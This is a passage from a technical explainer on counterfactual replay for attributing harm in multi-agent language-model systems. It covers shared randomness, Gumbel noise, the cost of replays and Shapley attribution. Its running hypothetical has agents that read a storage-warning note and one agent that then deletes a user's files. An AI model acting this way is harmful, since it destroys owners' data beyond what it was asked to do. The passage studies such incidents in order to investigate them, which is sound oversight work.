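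Replays of one incident are independent observations of that incident alone. A thousand of them could establish precisely what N did to these three agents, but would provide almost no evidence about whether storage warnings generally lead agents to delete files. For a general claim, each incident counts as one unit of analysis. Li and colleagues therefore treated their 30 games as the units, although they had 289 player-day combinations. They computed their intervals by resampling whole games, and their tests kept all the results from a game together.

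The same applies to *ReplayRCA*, which estimates that telling two of the better diagnosing models apart would take about 84 failures if they differed by 10 points, and about 337 if they differed by 5. It had only 62 failures, and running each one more often would not have made up for the shortage.

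## Reusing the randomness of the original run

Fresh runs show how often agent 3 deletes the files when N is absent (9.9% of the time in the example). The files' owner may instead ask whether they would have survived that day if nobody had posted N. To answer that, the replay must reuse the random draws from the recorded run. This is called shared randomness, or common random numbers in statistics.

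### The recorded run without the note

Suppose all three agents follow the rule given earlier for agent 1, so each acts if its random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability of acting.

The log of the recorded run does not contain the draws, but the actions it records limit what they could have been. Agent 1 posted after reading N, so U₁ was below 0.80. Agent 2 posted after reading N and agent 1's post, so U₂ was below 0.90. Agent 3 deleted the files after reading two posts, so U₃ was below 0.80. Any value within those limits is as likely as any other.

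If we remove N and keep the draws, agent 1 posts only if U₁ was below 0.10. We know U₁ was below 0.80, so the chance is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. We calculate the other chances the same way.

| Agent and action | What the agent reads without N | Acts if the draw is below | Known upper limit of the draw | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 posts | nothing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Agent 2 posts | agent 1's post | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.667 |
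| | nothing | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.056 |
| Agent 3 deletes | two posts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| | one post | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| | no posts | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.025 |

The four cases then add up as before:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Chance of this case | Agent 3 deletes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| posts | posts | 0.125 × 0.667 = 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |
| posts | silent | 0.125 × 0.333 = 0.042 | 0.500 | 0.021 |
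| silent | posts | 0.875 × 0.056 = 0.049 | 0.500 | 0.024 |
| silent | silent | 0.875 × 0.944 = 0.826 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.149** |

The chance that this run would have ended in deletion without N is therefore 14.9%, compared with 9.9% for a fresh run. It is higher because three agents acted in the recorded run, which suggests that their draws were low, and low draws make agents more likely to act with or without N. The effect is clearest for agent 3, which is certain to delete the files if both posts appear again, but with a new draw would leave them alone 20% of the time.

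Repeating this calculation for every run that could have happened with N and averaging the results gives 0.099 again. So 0.149 applies only to this run and doesn't change the estimate of N's average effect.

If the log did contain the draws, we could say definitely whether the files would have been deleted without N. With draws of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, both agents stay silent without N and the files survive. With draws of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.70, both agents post even without N, and agent 3 deletes the files. N made no difference to the outcome of that second run, although in general it raises the chance of deletion by 55 percentage points.

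### Why the log cannot settle the answer

The 0.149 depends on the assumption that low draws lead to action both with N and without it. Suppose instead that agent 1 still posts when U₁ is below 0.80 if N is present, but only when U₁ is above 0.90 if N is absent. Its probabilities of posting are still 0.80 and 0.10, but if its draw is below 0.80, it would not post without N.

If the other agents are changed in the same way, agent 2, with nothing to read, posts if its draw is above 0.95, and agent 3, with no posts to read, deletes if its draw is above 0.98. Agent 2's recorded draw was below 0.90 and agent 3's was below 0.80, so neither acts. The probability that this run would have ended in deletion without N is now 0.

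A coupling is a rule that links the random draws of two runs. These two couplings give the same probabilities in every experiment with fresh draws, so the quantity is not identifiable from such data, and no number of fresh replays could show which coupling is right. Fresh draws are another coupling, in which the recorded draw carries no information about what the agent would do without N. Under that coupling, the answer is 0.099.

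However, no coupling gives more than 0.149 here as long as the three agents' draws are independent of one another. This is because posts only ever make deletion more likely in the example, and the rule with low draws makes each agent as likely as possible to act again. The investigator could therefore tell the owner, without choosing a coupling, that removing N would have saved the files on that occasion with a probability of at least 85%. In a real case, they would first have to estimate the probabilities from many runs.

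When an agent has more than two options, even a natural rule can give odd results. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) demonstrates this by placing the options side by side on a line from 0 to 1 and choosing the one on which the draw lands. Say that agent 1 starts its message with one of four words:

| First word | Probability with N | Interval with N | Probability without N | Interval without N |
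|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.20 | 0–0.20 | 0.10 | 0–0.10 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.20–0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10–0.60 |
| Delete | 0.20 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Check | 0.10 | 0.90–1 | 0.25 | 0.75–1 |

A draw of 0.65 gives "Clean" with N and "Delete" without it, even though removing N leaves "Clean" equally likely and makes "Delete" less likely. If the list had "Check" before "Delete", the same draw would give "Check", so the answer to a causal question would depend on the order of a word list.

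### Gumbel noise

The same 2019 work proposes a sampler that avoids this, and Chatzi and colleagues applied it to language models. Instead of one draw for the whole list, every token v gets its own random number g(v). The sampler adds this to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum:

chosen token = the v with the largest log p(v) + g(v)

Each g(v) equals −log(−log u(v)), where u(v) is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. These values follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. To replay a message after a change, the investigator keeps the old g(v) and uses the new probabilities.

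Under this rule, a token can replace the recorded one only if its probability has risen relative to the recorded token's, a property called counterfactual stability. In the example above, "Delete" therefore cannot replace "Clean", but "Check" can. With only two options, the Gumbel rule is equivalent to the rule with low draws, so it would also give 0.149 if each agent's decision were a single yes-or-no token.

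Stability is a reasonable preference, but nothing in the log proves it right. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that its suitability depends on the application. Language models have one advantage over patients or economies here, because the sampler is a program that somebody wrote. If the operator ran a Gumbel sampler and kept its noise, the code determines what the model would have produced. If the server used another method, an investigator who applies the Gumbel rule afterwards is making an assumption.

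Keeping the noise takes little storage. Every token in the vocabulary needs its own random number at each step, and a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more. But Chatzi and colleagues saved only the state of the random number generator before each step and recomputed the numbers when needed.

They tested the method on answers that Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B gave to 2,000 questions. In each answer they replaced one token and had the model write the rest again, using either the noise from the original run or new noise. Reusing the original noise gave text closer to the original answer for both models at every setting they tried. The stability guarantee no longer holds when a sampler excludes unlikely tokens, as most do, but reusing the noise still gave closer text.

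Reusing the noise keeps a replay closer to the original run, but the two can still differ. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, touches its gold and loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed only her name, to Maeve, and reused the noise. The next sentences were the same, but Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Although the name seems irrelevant to the plot, changing it shifted the probabilities enough to change the ending. With several agents, such a difference in one message would pass to all those that read it.

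### Recovering the noise from text

If nobody saved the noise, an investigator with the model's weights can work backwards. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* describes the procedure, which does for tokens what the divisions above did for the three agents:

1. Feed the recorded text to the model and obtain its score for every possible token at each position.
2. Draw a random value for the highest sum of score and noise, which must belong to the token that the model actually wrote.
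3. Draw the sums for all the other tokens, each from the range below that highest value.
4. Subtract the scores from the sums. What remains is the noise.

The result is one set of noise values that could have produced the text, but probably not the set that produced it. The investigator should therefore repeat the procedure many times and report how often the files disappear. If a replayed message runs longer than the original, the extra tokens need new noise, because the recorded text contains no information about them.

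For student writing, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the target score in the prompt and replays the recovered noise. This moves the text towards the new score while keeping it similar to the original.

### The same token with another meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* argues against reusing randomness at the token level. An agent in a text game might meet a bear and choose option 2, which is to hide. In the altered game it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the token noise makes the agent more likely to choose 2 again, which would make a cautious agent seem to have become brave.

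The proposed alternative uses a label for the action's meaning, such as "cautious" or "brave". It infers the label's noise from the recorded label and uses that noise to work out how likely each label is in the new situation. It then weights the actions the model might take there by how well they fit those labels. The method only needs samples from the model, so it works even when the model's weights are secret, but the sampling can take a lot of compute.

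In one test, GPT-2 XL wrote 250 short biographies, and researchers altered the model's internal signals to shift it from writing about men to writing about women. They then checked whether each person's profession stayed the same. The profession changed in 40% of cases with token noise and in 4% with the profession as the label. In another test, they changed a word in Reddit comments that Llama 3.2 1B then continued. The emotion changed in 37% of cases with token noise and in 5% with labels.

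These scores show only that the method preserves the label it was built to preserve, because nobody knows how often the profession ought to have changed. The replays also depend on which label the investigator chooses. If the label is "advises a clean-up", the method will favour replays in which agent 1 gives that advice again, but if it is "reacts to a storage warning", the recorded post is little evidence of what agent 1 would do without a warning.

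Labels still work for the question about the files. The calculation of 0.149 already used labels, since it counted "posts the advice" as one choice regardless of wording. An investigator could do the same with a hosted model by estimating each agent's probabilities from fresh runs.

### Shared draws as a way to save runs

Shared draws have another use that has nothing to do with one particular run. To estimate N's average effect, the investigator can generate a new set of draws, use it in one null replay and one removal replay, and repeat this with further sets. Each run is still an ordinary random run by itself, so the average effect does not change. What changes is the noise in the comparison. If D is 1 when the files disappear and 0 when they don't, the variance of the difference within a pair is

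Var(D with N − D without N) = Var(D with N) + Var(D without N) − 2 Cov(D with N, D without N)

Shared draws make the two outcomes rise and fall together, which increases the covariance term and reduces the total.

In the example, the variance is 0.317 with independent draws and 0.247 with shared ones, so sharing draws reduces the number of runs needed by only about 22%. The reduction is small because removing N changes so much that the two runs in a pair soon have little in common. A milder wording of N might instead lower agent 1's chance of posting from 0.80 to 0.78 and affect nothing else. The probability of deletion would then fall by 0.02 × (0.76 − 0.21) = 0.011. For a change this small, the formula from the previous section gives about 29,700 runs of each kind with independent draws. With shared draws, about 700 pairs are enough because most pairs end identically.

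Sharing random draws can reduce variance even more in simulations. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) estimates how much an agent's firefighting helped by replaying a simulated fire with and without it. Across 32 saved moments, the variance of the estimates was 934 times larger when the two replays used separate random draws for the fire than when they shared them. Fighting the fire appeared to make matters worse in 46.9% of the estimates with separate draws and in none with shared draws.

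In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. To find out whether a decision, such as a search query, had helped, they changed it, let the agent continue and compared the outcomes. To check the results, they estimated the true effect of 1,036 decisions from 128 runs each. Among decisions whose effect was not negligible, a single comparison got the direction of the effect wrong for 21.7% with independent random draws and 6.9% with shared draws.

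The benefit again depended on the size of the effect. The correlation between paired outcomes was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with the largest effects. Shared draws therefore help most with the small effects that would otherwise take thousands of runs to measure.

Reusing random numbers can also increase the number of runs needed. According to *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, theorists can prove a benefit only for limited classes of systems. An important condition is monotonicity, which means that a change in one direction always moves the outcome in the same direction. The example meets this condition because an extra post never makes deletion less likely. A reviewer agent that becomes suspicious when two agents give the same advice would violate it, and paired runs could then differ more than independent ones. The average would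 still be right, as Surio and colleagues prove for their method, but the investigator would need more runs.

### One extra message can shift every later draw

Starting the original run and the replay from the same seed lets them share randomness only until they make a different number of draws.

The run with draws of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.70 ends in deletion with or without N. Suppose the next number in the sequence is 0.95 and that, when N is absent, a fourth agent, whose messages nobody reads, writes something after agent 1's turn. That message uses up 0.55, so agent 2 gets 0.70 and stays silent, and agent 3 gets 0.95 and leaves the files alone. N then wrongly appears to have caused the deletion, because an irrelevant message shifted the draws for agents 2 and 3 by one number.

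Language models have this problem at almost every step, because they use a random draw for each token. If agent 1's post is one word longer in the replay, all the text after it is generated with different draws than in the original run.

People who simulate epidemics know the problem well. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that most epidemic simulations take every random number from one sequence. If a vaccine prevents one infection, all later random numbers are used for different people and purposes, so a harmless vaccine can appear to kill people who had no contact with it.

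Klein and colleagues rebuilt the system so that each draw belongs to a fixed purpose:

- Every kind of decision, such as whether an infection becomes severe, has its own sequence of random numbers. The software sets each sequence to a known position at every time step, so earlier use does not matter.
- Every simulated person has a slot, which is a fixed place in each sequence. The person in slot 5 always takes the number in that place, no matter how many others face the same decision.
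- A newborn's slot comes from a random draw that belongs to a parent. If the software numbered babies in order of birth, one additional birth would change the slots of all later babies. Two babies may get the same slot by chance, and then they share their luck, so the system needs many more slots than people.
- For an event between two people, such as an infection, the software combines a number from each of them. A third person's arrival or death does not affect the result.

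They compared this with the usual practice of giving both runs the same seed but only one sequence of random numbers. In a simulation of 100,000 people, they tested a treatment against severe bleeding after childbirth. With the new system, they needed 38 times fewer simulations to estimate deaths with the same precision when 10% of mothers received the treatment, but only 3 times fewer when 90% did. For a vaccine against an infectious disease, they needed more than 10 times fewer simulations at 5% coverage and about 20% fewer at 90%.

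The savings also shrink with time. For a programme against HIV, Klein and colleagues needed 24 times fewer simulations to estimate the infections averted after 5 years, but only 1.4 times fewer after 50 years, because by then the programme had affected almost everyone. A long cascade is likely to behave the same way, with large savings for the first few messages and small ones for the final outcome.

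Surio and colleagues use the same idea for text. They compute the noise for each token from a key that identifies the run, the agent's turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line. If one turn is longer than in the original run, the next turn still starts with the noise assigned to it, and if one line changes, the following line can match the original again. This added about 2% to text generation time. The average correlation between paired outcomes was 0.57 with these keys and 0.29 with a single seed per run.

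### A key for a message that did not exist

With several agents, "turn 7" is a poor key for the noise, because an extra message shifts turn 7 to a different agent. A better key combines the agent, the task and the message the agent is answering. Agent 2's reply to agent 1 then keeps the same noise even if a fourth agent has spoken in between.

A message that isn't in the recorded run needs a key that no recorded message has used. Suppose that agent 1, without N, asks a fourth agent for the disk figures. The key could be "agent 1, first question to agent 4, this task", and the key for the answer could be derived from the key for the question. The new messages then don't change the random draws for any other message. Because the recorded run has no draws for the new messages, the investigator should repeat the replay with different noise for them each time, while keeping the recorded noise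 for the old messages.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a message in the replay is new. For example, agent 2 may have posted after reading agent 1's advice in the recorded run, then post again in the replay even though agent 1 is silent. If the random draw is stored under a key such as "agent 2's first post", the two posts count as the same and the replay reuses the draw. If the key is "agent 2's reply to agent 1", the replayed post counts as new and gets a new draw. In the example, the choice of key only moves the answer from 0.149 to 0.147, but it could matter a great deal in a long conversation.

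*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) argues that no software can make this choice for the researcher, because each key reflects a different assumption about what stays the same between the two runs. Using a very simple key assumes that many different events share random draws. If the key is very detailed, the two runs have hardly any events in common, which is close to using fresh draws. The researcher should therefore fix the keys before looking at the results and report them.

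### What a zero means

Shared draws can distinguish the useless steps in Mahale's artificial chain from the decisive retrieval, although fresh draws could not. When the later draws keep their recorded values, redrawing a useless step has exactly zero effect in every run. In the run that scored 1, redrawing the retrieval or the tool call has the same effect as it does with fresh draws.

The reverse does not hold, because the decisive step can also come out at exactly zero. Suppose that the recorded draw was one of the 10% that make the tool call return the opposite of the retrieval's value. Reusing this draw makes it do so again whatever the retrieval returns:

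- If the retrieval returns 1, the tool call returns 0 and the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- If the retrieval returns 0, the tool call returns 1 and the score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The retrieval influences the score in two ways that cancel out, so it appears to have no effect. If the tool call stays as recorded, redrawing the retrieval changes the average score by 0.25. This cancellation happens in about one run in ten (9.74% of Mahale's 20,000 simulated runs). More replays of such a run would not reveal the two influences, because the zero is exact. The cancellation depends on the equal weights, and Mahale found no exact zeros at five other settings.

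The zero is correct for that run's score, which a different retrieval would have left unchanged, but it doesn't show that the retrieval did nothing. An outcome with only two values, such as whether the files are deleted, produces zeros more easily and without any cancellation. Under the rule with low draws, 14.9% of runs like the recorded one would end in deletion with or without N. An investigator who replayed one of these might conclude that the note was harmless, and the next team to receive it would face the same 55-point increase in risk.

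### How quickly two runs drift apart

If the model's probabilities have changed, two messages can differ even when the runs share the same noise. The usual measure of the change is total variation distance, the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. In the table of first words, "Archive" lost 0.10 and "Delete" lost 0.05, so the distance is 0.15. No coupling can make two runs choose the same token with probability greater than 1 minus this distance, which here is 85%.

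How close a sampler gets to this limit depends on its rule for choosing tokens. In the example, placing the words along a line gives the same word 65% of the time, and Gumbel noise gives it about 78% of the time. Reaching the full 85% requires a maximal coupling. This method keeps the recorded token if its probability has not fallen. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability equal to the new probability divided by the old. If the token is not kept, the method draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability rose.

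Mahale measured the gap with artificial lists of 32 tokens. At a distance of 0.179, a maximal coupling gave the same token with probability 0.821, while one shared draw along a line did so with probability 0.412. The shared draw matched less often because a change early in the list moves the boundaries of every later token.

Only the 0.821 carries over to other settings. When Mahale created almost the same distance in another way, the line rule reached 0.595. With longer lists (up to 100,000 tokens), the line rule's agreement fell as low as 0.0044, while the maximal coupling stayed at 0.820. All these tests were synthetic and used no language model, so 0.412 is not an estimate for a real sampler.

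A maximal coupling needs both the old and the new probabilities. Gumbel noise needs only the new ones, which is why *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) recommends it for two parties who share random numbers but cannot see each other's probabilities. A bound in Surio and colleagues' work guarantees that two draws agree with probability at least (1 − d) / (1 + d) when their distributions are a distance d apart. For Mahale's distance of 0.179, this is about 0.70, regardless of vocabulary size.

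Small differences build up over a message. If the distance is 0.005 at each of 200 tokens, the same bound guarantees only a 14% chance that the whole message comes out the same. Once one token differs, the distance usually grows because later tokens follow different text. Surio and colleagues therefore expect reusing the randomness to help less in long runs and at high temperatures. Their agents worked alone and made at most eight searches, so the experiments don't show how long a group of agents would keep matching the original run.

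### What hosted models would have to expose

An investigator can do all of this on their own servers if the model is open-weight, but with a hosted model they can do only what the company supports.

| What the company provides | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Text only | Run fresh replays, set limits on the answer for the recorded run, or couple the runs by meaning |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step | Recover possible noise from the recorded text, or use a maximal coupling |
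| The random key behind every token, and a sampler that accepts it | Replay the run with its actual draws |

A list of the few most likely tokens is not enough to recover the noise, because any token in the vocabulary might be sampled after the change. The investigator also needs every token that the model sampled, including any reasoning that the company does not normally display, because those tokens and the randomness behind them are part of the message's history. A single seed for the whole request does not solve the problem of shifting draws, since the investigator cannot realign the noise after a change in length.

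The company would also have to state the sampling rule, including the temperature, any cut-off for unlikely tokens and, if the sampler arranges tokens along a line, their order. It would need to supply the software and hardware details on Mahale's list too, including whether the servers are batch-invariant. A null replay with the recorded draws is a simple check on all of this, because it should reproduce the recorded run word for word.

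Companies may not want to publish full probabilities, which reveal a lot about a model. They could instead run the replay themselves. The investigator would send the identifier of the recorded call and the changed input, and the company would return the text that the original random draws produce. This would protect the model's details, but the investigator would have to trust the company's account of its own system unless an outside evaluator could check it.

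## The cost of testing one input, many inputs and combinations

A replay runs real models, so most of its cost is the number of calls to them. Testing one input takes

calls = downstream calls × repetitions × 2

A downstream call is any model call whose input depended on the removed content, and the factor of 2 accounts for the null replays. In the three-agent example, three downstream calls and 13 repetitions make 78 calls (2 × 3 × 13), which cost less than ten dollars even with an expensive model. The number of calls rises quickly with more agents, and far more quickly when the investigator has to consider combinations of several suspected inputs.

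### How far one note reaches

Groups of a thousand agents are now plausible. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's own tests the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Suppose 1,000 agents each act once per round for ten rounds. Three of them read a note in the first round, and every message reaches three new agents in the next round.

| Round | Downstream calls if agents forget earlier rounds | Downstream calls if agents keep their history |
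|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 48 |
| 4 | 81 | 192 |
| 5 | 243 | 768 |
| 6 | 729 | 1,000 |
| 7 to 10 | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| **Total** | **5,092** | **6,023** |

An agent that keeps no history is downstream only in rounds where it has just read an affected message. An agent that keeps its history stays downstream in every later round, so the number of downstream agents quadruples each round instead of tripling. Both totals are upper limits, because several messages may reach the same agent and the trace may stop early where a replayed message means the same as the original.

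Tracing saves at least about 40% of the 10,000 calls, nearly all of them in the first five rounds, so the number of calls a test needs depends heavily on when the harm occurred. If the files disappeared in round 5, the investigator can stop each replay there, after re-running at most 1,023 of 5,000 calls. If they disappeared in round 10, each replay re-runs up to 6,023 calls, and a test with 50 removal replays and 50 null replays takes up to 602,300.

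### Twenty suspects

Investigators seldom know in advance which input to remove. Take a smaller group in which each input has 300 downstream calls, and suppose that 20 posts, files and tool results could have started the cascade. With 50 repetitions, removing each of them in turn takes

20 × 300 × 50 = 300,000 calls

The null replays add only 15,000, because all 20 comparisons can use the same set if every replay starts from the same saved point. Fifty repetitions give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deletion rate from 65% to about 38%. Correcting for 20 comparisons would nearly double the number of repetitions needed.

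Because the comparisons share one control, all 20 inputs will look harmful at once if the null replays happen to contain unusually many deletions. Making the control larger than each removal set reduces this risk. For a fixed total number of runs, the comparisons are most precise when the control is about √20, or 4.5, times as large as each removal set, which here means about 224 null replays.

Testing combinations of inputs soon takes too many replays to be practical. With 20 inputs, there are 190 ways to remove two and 1,048,575 ways to remove at least one.

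| What the investigator removes | Different removals | Calls, without the control |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 1 | 15,000 |
| Each of 20 inputs in turn | 20 | 300,000 |
| Every pair | 190 | 2.85 million |
| Every non-empty combination | 1,048,575 | about 16 billion |

The last two rows are probably too low, since removing two inputs affects every call that depended on either.

### Causes that hide behind each other

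Testing inputs one at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose agent 1 reads two storage warnings and posts its advice with the probabilities below. In the first case, either warning is enough to prompt the advice, and in the second, both are needed.

| Warnings that agent 1 reads | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The first only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
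| The second only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If either warning is enough for agent 1, removing one changes nothing, and an investigator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither had an effect, though removing both lowers the probability by 0.70. If agent 1 needs both warnings, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.40, twice the effect of removing both.

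The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total without missing anything or counting it twice. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and noting how much the outcome changes when each arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Written out for input i among n inputs, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

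The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the probability of the outcome when only the inputs in S are present. When either warning alone is enough, the one added first raises the probability by 0.70 and the other adds nothing. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.35.

When agent 1 needs both warnings, the second to arrive contributes the 0.70, and each again gets 0.35. The Shapley values are therefore the same in two situations that call for different action. Removing one warning prevents the harm if agent 1 needs both, but has no effect if either is enough. With only two suspected inputs, reporting the four probabilities themselves is better.

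### Estimating the Shapley value

An exact calculation for 20 inputs needs all 1,048,576 sets. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo estimation: draw some orders at random, run the replays that each order requires and average the contributions. An order of 20 inputs passes through 21 sets, from none present to all present. One replay per set is enough, because the average over many orders also smooths out the luck of individual runs. Fifty orders then take

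50 × 21 × 300 = 315,000 calls

This equals the total for 20 single removals and their control. The precision is also similar. If two warnings are each enough on their own, the estimate of 0.35 for either one would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

So cost alone is a poor reason to prefer single removals. A better reason is that they stay much closer to the recorded run, while most of the sets in a random order lack many inputs. An agent that has lost fifteen of its twenty files and messages may have nothing to do, or may spend its time asking for the missing material, and its behavior then is little evidence of what happened in the recorded run.

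Shah applies the method to the steps of one agent's run. A set S contains the steps that keep their recorded actions, while the agent chooses again at all the others, and v(S) is the share of the resulting runs that end badly. Shah pairs every random order of steps with its reverse to reduce noise. When two orders pass through the same set, the program replays it again, because reusing the old results would make the estimates look more certain than they are. The program runs each order to the end, because stopping once the contributions look small can miss a decisive late step.

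The test case was an artificial run that ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong, while a third step had no effect. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. They summed to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91.

We can check the split by hand. The total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If one step stays bad, keeping the other bad too raises the chance of failure from 0.30 to 1, so it contributes 0.70. If the first step is chosen again instead, keeping the other bad raises the chance only from 0.09 to 0.30, so it contributes 0.21. The average is 0.455 for each step, very close to the estimates. Using only one of these contributions for both steps would give a total of 1.40 or 0.42 instead of 0.91.

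The test shows that the program computes what it should. Because the test uses only three steps and known probabilities, it doesn't show how many replays a long run with real models would need.

### What complexity theory adds

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to determine actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, when every rule and random draw is known. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a dry forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each was a cause, because without it there would have been no fire. If either was enough, removing one at a time identifies neither as a cause, just as with the two storage warnings.

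Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed definitions in 2001 and 2005 that avoid this problem by letting the tester change other things too. Without the match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. The match counts as a cause for the same reason. Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is stricter and lets the tester hold other things fixed only as they actually were. Under this definition, the lightning and the match are a cause only together. It therefore distinguishes the two columns of the table above, which the Shapley value cannot do.

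A graded measure can also separate them. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) describes the "degree of responsibility", which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the suspected cause decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before any one voter was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a degree of 1. Each storage warning has a degree of 1/2 if either is enough for agent 1, and 1 if agent 1 needs both.

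How hard it is to decide whether something was a cause depends on the definition of a cause. A problem is in the class NP if someone given the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes". The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves every case of them quickly. Under the modified definition, the hint specifies which variables to hold fixed and how to change the suspect, and a single calculation confirms that the event disappears. The older definitions also require the event to persist under many further combinations of changes, so even checking the hint is hard. This puts the problem one level up, in the class Σ₂ᴾ. For a set of several suspects, one must also check that none is superfluous, which leads to the classes with a D in the table.

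| Definition | One suspect | A set of suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete if all variables are yes-or-no, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Never necessary, since causes are always single |
| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition in 2002. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the results for the updated definition, and Halpern proved those for the modified one.

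The problem is easier for some systems. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) examines the diagrams engineers use to show how failures of parts combine to bring down a whole machine. For these fault trees, the problem is NP-complete under the original and updated definitions, but a computer can solve it in polynomial time under the modified one, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the tree's size.

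These results describe the worst case, and a cascade with one obvious cause may be much easier to investigate. But they assume that each combination is easy to evaluate because the rules are written down. With language models, an investigator needs thousands of calls to evaluate a single combination, and even then gets only an estimate.

### Removing one agent at a time

Several shortcuts avoid testing every combination. The simplest is to remove each item once, with all the others in place, and use the resulting ranking as an estimate of the Shapley ranking. *Agent That Matters* (2026) tested this on MetaGPT, a system that divides programming work among agents with roles such as product manager and quality engineer. Removing one agent at a time was a reliable substitute for the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which gives every combination equal weight. The product manager was indispensable,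 while the quality engineer contributed nothing or made the results slightly worse.

Lu and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, using the teams whose agents they had removed or switched to other models. The rank correlation between single removals and Shapley values averaged 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of intervention, and Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens. The teams had only four to six agents, so calculating Shapley values exactly required 16 to 64 combinations, compared with five to seven for single removals.

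Part of the agreement came from bottlenecks. If a team fails without its orchestrator, any method will rank the orchestrator first. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place throughout, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. In the office-work tasks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50, because two agents had the same role. Removing either made little difference, so most of the team looked nearly worthless when agents were removed one at a time, although those agents contributed in smaller teams.

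Shared inputs probably resemble the office team more than MetaGPT. A message board often carries the same warning several times, and it rarely contains a single post that everything depends on. If so, removing one input at a time works least well in the cases where an investigator is likely to need it. Grouping inputs helps. If five posts repeat one warning, the investigator can treat them as one input and remove all five together, but the result won't show what any one of them did.

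Lu and colleagues found that asking a language model to imagine the removal is unreliable, and it does not always use fewer tokens than actually removing the input. In the Minecraft-like game, imagining the removal took 0.41 million tokens, against 2.17 million for actual removal, but in the MetaGPT experiment it took considerably more tokens than actual removal.

### Predicting where to look

Another approach is to run replays only where they are likely to reveal an effect. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents in a system by their influence on its final output, and reports consistent rankings across 30 use cases. For shared inputs, a ranking of individual events would be more useful.

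Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, built such a ranking. They removed events such as messages, memory entries and tool calls one at a time from recorded runs and replayed the rest to measure each one's effect. Then they trained a small statistical model to predict the ranking from 13 features of the log, including how central an event is in the graph of messages, how new its content is and whether it entered an agent's memory. After training, the model scores a log in milliseconds without calling a language model.

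Cha and colleagues mainly measure the share of the five most influential events that the predictor puts in its own top five. The predictor scored 0.93 on kinds of runs absent from its training. A method that first replays some of the candidates scored 0.91 and needed 11.8 replay calls per run. This comparison favors the predictor because the two scores come from different evaluations. Choosing the most central events scored 0.65 in the replay method's evaluation but 0.74 in the predictor's. Random choice scored 0.45. Cha and colleagues say that active replay works better when there is enough money for it.

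The training data raises two larger problems for removal replay. It came from deterministic replays, so every event had one fixed effect, and Cha and colleagues leave sampled messages to future work. It also came from removing one event at a time. If two warnings were each enough to produce the outcome, both would have received an effect of zero, and the predictor would have learned to ignore such pairs.

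Most of the runs were adapted from ordinary question-answering, summarising and programming tasks. On runs that a small live model produced, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was lower, at 0.55, but still higher than centrality's 0.29.

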